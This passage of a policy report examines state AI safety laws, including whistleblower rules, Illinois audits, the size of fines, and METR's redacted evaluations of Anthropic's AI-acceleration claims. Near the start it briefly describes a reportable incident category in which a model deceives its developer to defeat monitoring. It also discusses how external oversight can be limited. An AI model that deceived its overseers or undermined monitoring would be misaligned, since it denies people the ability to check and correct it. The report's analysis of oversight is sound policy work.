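The definition leaves out many near misses. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it leads to death or injury, so officials may learn of a theft too late to prevent the damage. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed certain categories to incidents that cause actual harm. One category requires no injury. It covers cases where a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, deceives its developer to defeat monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic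 risk.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, including unreleased models. The summaries are confidential, so outside researchers cannot check them.

### Protection for employees who speak up

An employee may know what a company's report leaves out but fear losing their job for revealing it. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. It also bars contracts that would silence them. It protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists.

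Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. According to PolicyRisk, they must provide monthly updates on each report and brief directors every quarter, and a court can shift the burden of proof to the employer in a retaliation case.

These whistleblower rules protect fewer people than might notice a violation. California's legislators removed contractors from the bill. In Illinois, a "covered employee" is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on an unrelated team who finds a hidden test result may not qualify. Whistleblowers under a treaty between states would also risk retaliation, but from a government.

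### What an auditor can check

An auditor can look for breaches without waiting for an employee to take the personal risk of reporting them. An early draft of SB 53 included audits but delayed them until 2030 to let the young auditing industry grow, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The final law does not include audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

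The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents, but the company can forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises.

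The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It also sends the state a redacted copy, so the officials who could impose a fine might not see the most important passage. The company must keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, and investigators could presumably demand it in a lawsuit.

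An audit of this kind measures a company against a framework that the company wrote, so passing the audit reveals little about safety if the framework promises little. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra also argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor could confirm that a company ran the test it promised, but not that passing the test makes a model safe.

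### Are the fines large enough?

A $1 million fine is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Suppose a developer skips a test it promised, releases a model early and earns an extra $5 million. A fine does not take back those earnings, so the deterrence condition for a violator that keeps its gain applies, D ≥ G/(sP). Even if a $1 million fine were certain to follow detection, D would have to be at least 5, which is impossible.

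An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum fine at $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. With that fine, a detection probability of 0.5 would have been enough. California's attorney general could partly make up the difference by treating one episode as several violations. Eight fines at the current maximum would lower the required detection probability to about 0.63.

A company that breaks a safety promise can also lose customers and staff, and if it sells shares, investors it misled can sue. These losses may harm the company more than a fine would, but they are harder to predict, and they too depend on somebody discovering the breach.

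### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows what an outside evaluator can discover. Anthropic agreed to it although none of the three state laws required it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, which argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

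Later in the year, METR published reviews under three different sets of terms.

| Published in 2026 | What METR worked from | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Mainly company information, including 212 benchmark scores, plus a few tests by METR | Could edit the summary, subject to METR's approval |
| 20 October | Only the company's internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review; redacted nothing |
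| 5 November | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the key evidence |

METR's September summary (2026) was about a model called Claude Mythos 5.1. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their October review "relatively lightweight". By then Anthropic had announced broader access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six evaluators moved into the company's offices and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions. But Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

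### What the August report left out

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

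In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into its products. METR also read a private version of the report. In that version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic considered the estimate more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

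METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but said these models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. One of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

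The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, given how uncertain both figures are. The more important omission from the public version was Anthropic's acknowledgement that the true figure might exceed two. The omission would probably be hard to punish under SB 53, because the public sentence matched the central estimate and the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. An Illinois auditor could at least compare the two versions, as METR did.

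### Evidence that the public cannot see

METR also made its own estimate of the acceleration. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's data and held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team found that scores on the company's index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

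Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thought AI might account for about 80% of the current acceleration but stressed that this was a guess. The public figures are therefore clearer evidence of some acceleration than of a doubling.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it added a table describing what it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

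Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety research and improving its models' capabilities. METR had not reached any conclusion on that question.

Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to give evaluators deep access and let them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. This is a reasonable answer to the trade-off between transparency and security, which here arises between rival companies instead of states. The drawback is that the company whose claims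 are being checked decides which evidence is too sensitive to publish.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Bank supervisors do not depend on the bank's goodwill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more favourable. He praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions as a condition of it, but urges Congress to demand the full report.

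Anthropic moved closer to METR's view within days. In early November, it wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, as Cotra notes. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR's assessment may have hastened the change, but the first filing shows that Anthropic was already considering it.

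### What the layers have in common

The layers look less independent once one asks where each gets its information and who can cut it off.

| Layer | Main source of information | How the company can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and release reports | The company | It chooses the thresholds and redacts the text |
| Incident reports | The company, though the public can also file reports | It may fail to notice or record an incident |
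| Illinois audit | Company records | It hires and pays the auditor |
| METR's assessment | Company data and staff, with some tests by METR | It controls access and redactions |
| Whistleblowers | What employees see at work | It can keep knowledge to a small group |

Suppose the first four layers and a whistleblower each have a 0.3 chance of revealing a breach. If all five were independent, the chance that at least one reveals it would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. But if managers keep the breach out of the company's records, the first four may all miss it, leaving only the whistleblower's 0.3 chance.

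METR's own tests and direct contact with a company's staff help because they provide evidence that the company did not select. But METR usually needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model. For its September summary, METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days.

Auditors can depend on developers for money, access or both. METR took no payment for its November assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic therefore had no fee to withhold, but it could refuse access next time, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might lead it to do so. An Illinois auditor will have a legal right to see documents, but will know that the developer can hire someone else the following year. The ban on fees that depend on the result does not remove that pressure. A state could reduce it by choosing the auditor itself and paying from a levy on developers,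 but none of the three laws does this.

Personal ties matter too. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for financial auditors. Such rules would be hard to apply strictly in a field where few people have the expertise and many of them know one another.

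### Do three laws do more than one?

Critics of state regulation object that overlapping laws make companies repeat the same paperwork. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging "patchwork" of state rules. From 2027, a developer may have to report a single serious incident to California within 15 days and to New York and Illinois within 72 hours. These three reports provide only one layer of detection, since the same company writes them all from the same records.

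But the extra cost is probably modest. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance apart from the Illinois audits, and Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois largely modelled its law on the other two. A company could therefore use much the same framework in all three states. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". The Illinois bill also requires officials to identify federal reporting rules that are at least as strict, which could eventually reduce duplicate filings.

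Overlap is more useful in enforcement. If three state attorneys general each independently had a 0.25 chance of acting on a known breach, there would be a 1 − 0.75³, or about 0.58, chance that at least one would act. The true figure is probably lower, because each might wait for the others. But a company would find it harder to escape punishment by winning over a single state government, and fines from several states could add up.

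The states can also fill gaps in one another's laws. California requires no audit, but its attorney general will be able to read the summaries that companies publish under Illinois law and investigate any breach they reveal. The Illinois audits will not begin before 2028, however, and they might never take place if Congress overrides all three laws before then.
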